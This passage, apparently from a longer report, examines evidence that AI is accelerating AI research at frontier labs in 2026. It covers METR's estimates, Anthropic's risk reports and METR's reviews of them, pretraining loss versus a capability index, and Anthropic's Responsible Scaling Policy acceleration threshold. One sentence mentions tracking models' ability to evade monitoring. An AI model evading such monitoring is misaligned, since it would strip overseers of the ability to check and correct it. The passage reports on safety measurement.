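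METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a speed-up of about 1.7× due to AI. Applying the 80% to the ends of METR's overall range gives 1.2× to 2.6×, and the 80% is also uncertain.

The share of research that AI does is a more direct measure of the cause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Such a rise justifies a higher prior probability that growth has sped up.

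But the timing only partly fits. METR measures the faster growth from October 2025, and TasteVal's break is in December, yet Claude still led almost none of the research in February 2026. AI can speed up research without leading it, for example by writing code, but a cause that grew mainly in the spring and summer of 2026 cannot explain much of a change in the previous autumn. METR itself attributes the acceleration of late 2025 partly to factors other than AI.

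Estimates of what caused an acceleration can be as unreliable as measurements of the acceleration itself. Todd cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6×. Todd calculated that a 1.6× gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2×, because research also depends on compute. He concluded that AI assistance could not explain the Mythos jump.

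METR had criticised similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

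The next dispute was about the speed-up itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the speed-up had already exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97×. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

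### Measuring the pace with several series

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would not be enough. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists two other objections. Developers can change the loss figure by adjusting the training mix or the format of the evaluation, and a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

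The examples show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on AECI, about a year of growth at Anthropic's old rate. A break test on loss would miss that gain. Loss is still useful alongside a capability score, because if capability starts growing faster while the loss curve keeps its old slope, the change probably came from reinforcement learning or from how the model works when answering, rather than from better pretraining. Developers calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

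Anthropic plans to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Tracking several series makes it easier to separate causes but creates more chances for a false alarm. Three independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time, so the companies would need to decide in advance how many alarms should count as evidence of a change.

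### A threshold based on expected progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do, contains a threshold for acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, read the results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

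A factor of two is difficult to verify because it depends on the old growth rate as well as the new one. If the frontier now grows by 28.8 points a year, as the Mythos system card estimated for a break at Opus 4.5, the ratio is 1.86 with that card's old rate of 15.5 points a year and 2.1 with the Opus 4.7 system card's 13.6. Whether Anthropic had met the condition would therefore depend on which of these two estimates of the old rate, published nine days apart, was used.

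On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the policy says "expect", the company can act without waiting the months or years that a break test might need. The declaration is therefore a forecast by people who can see unreleased models, and outsiders can test it only as those models' scores become public.
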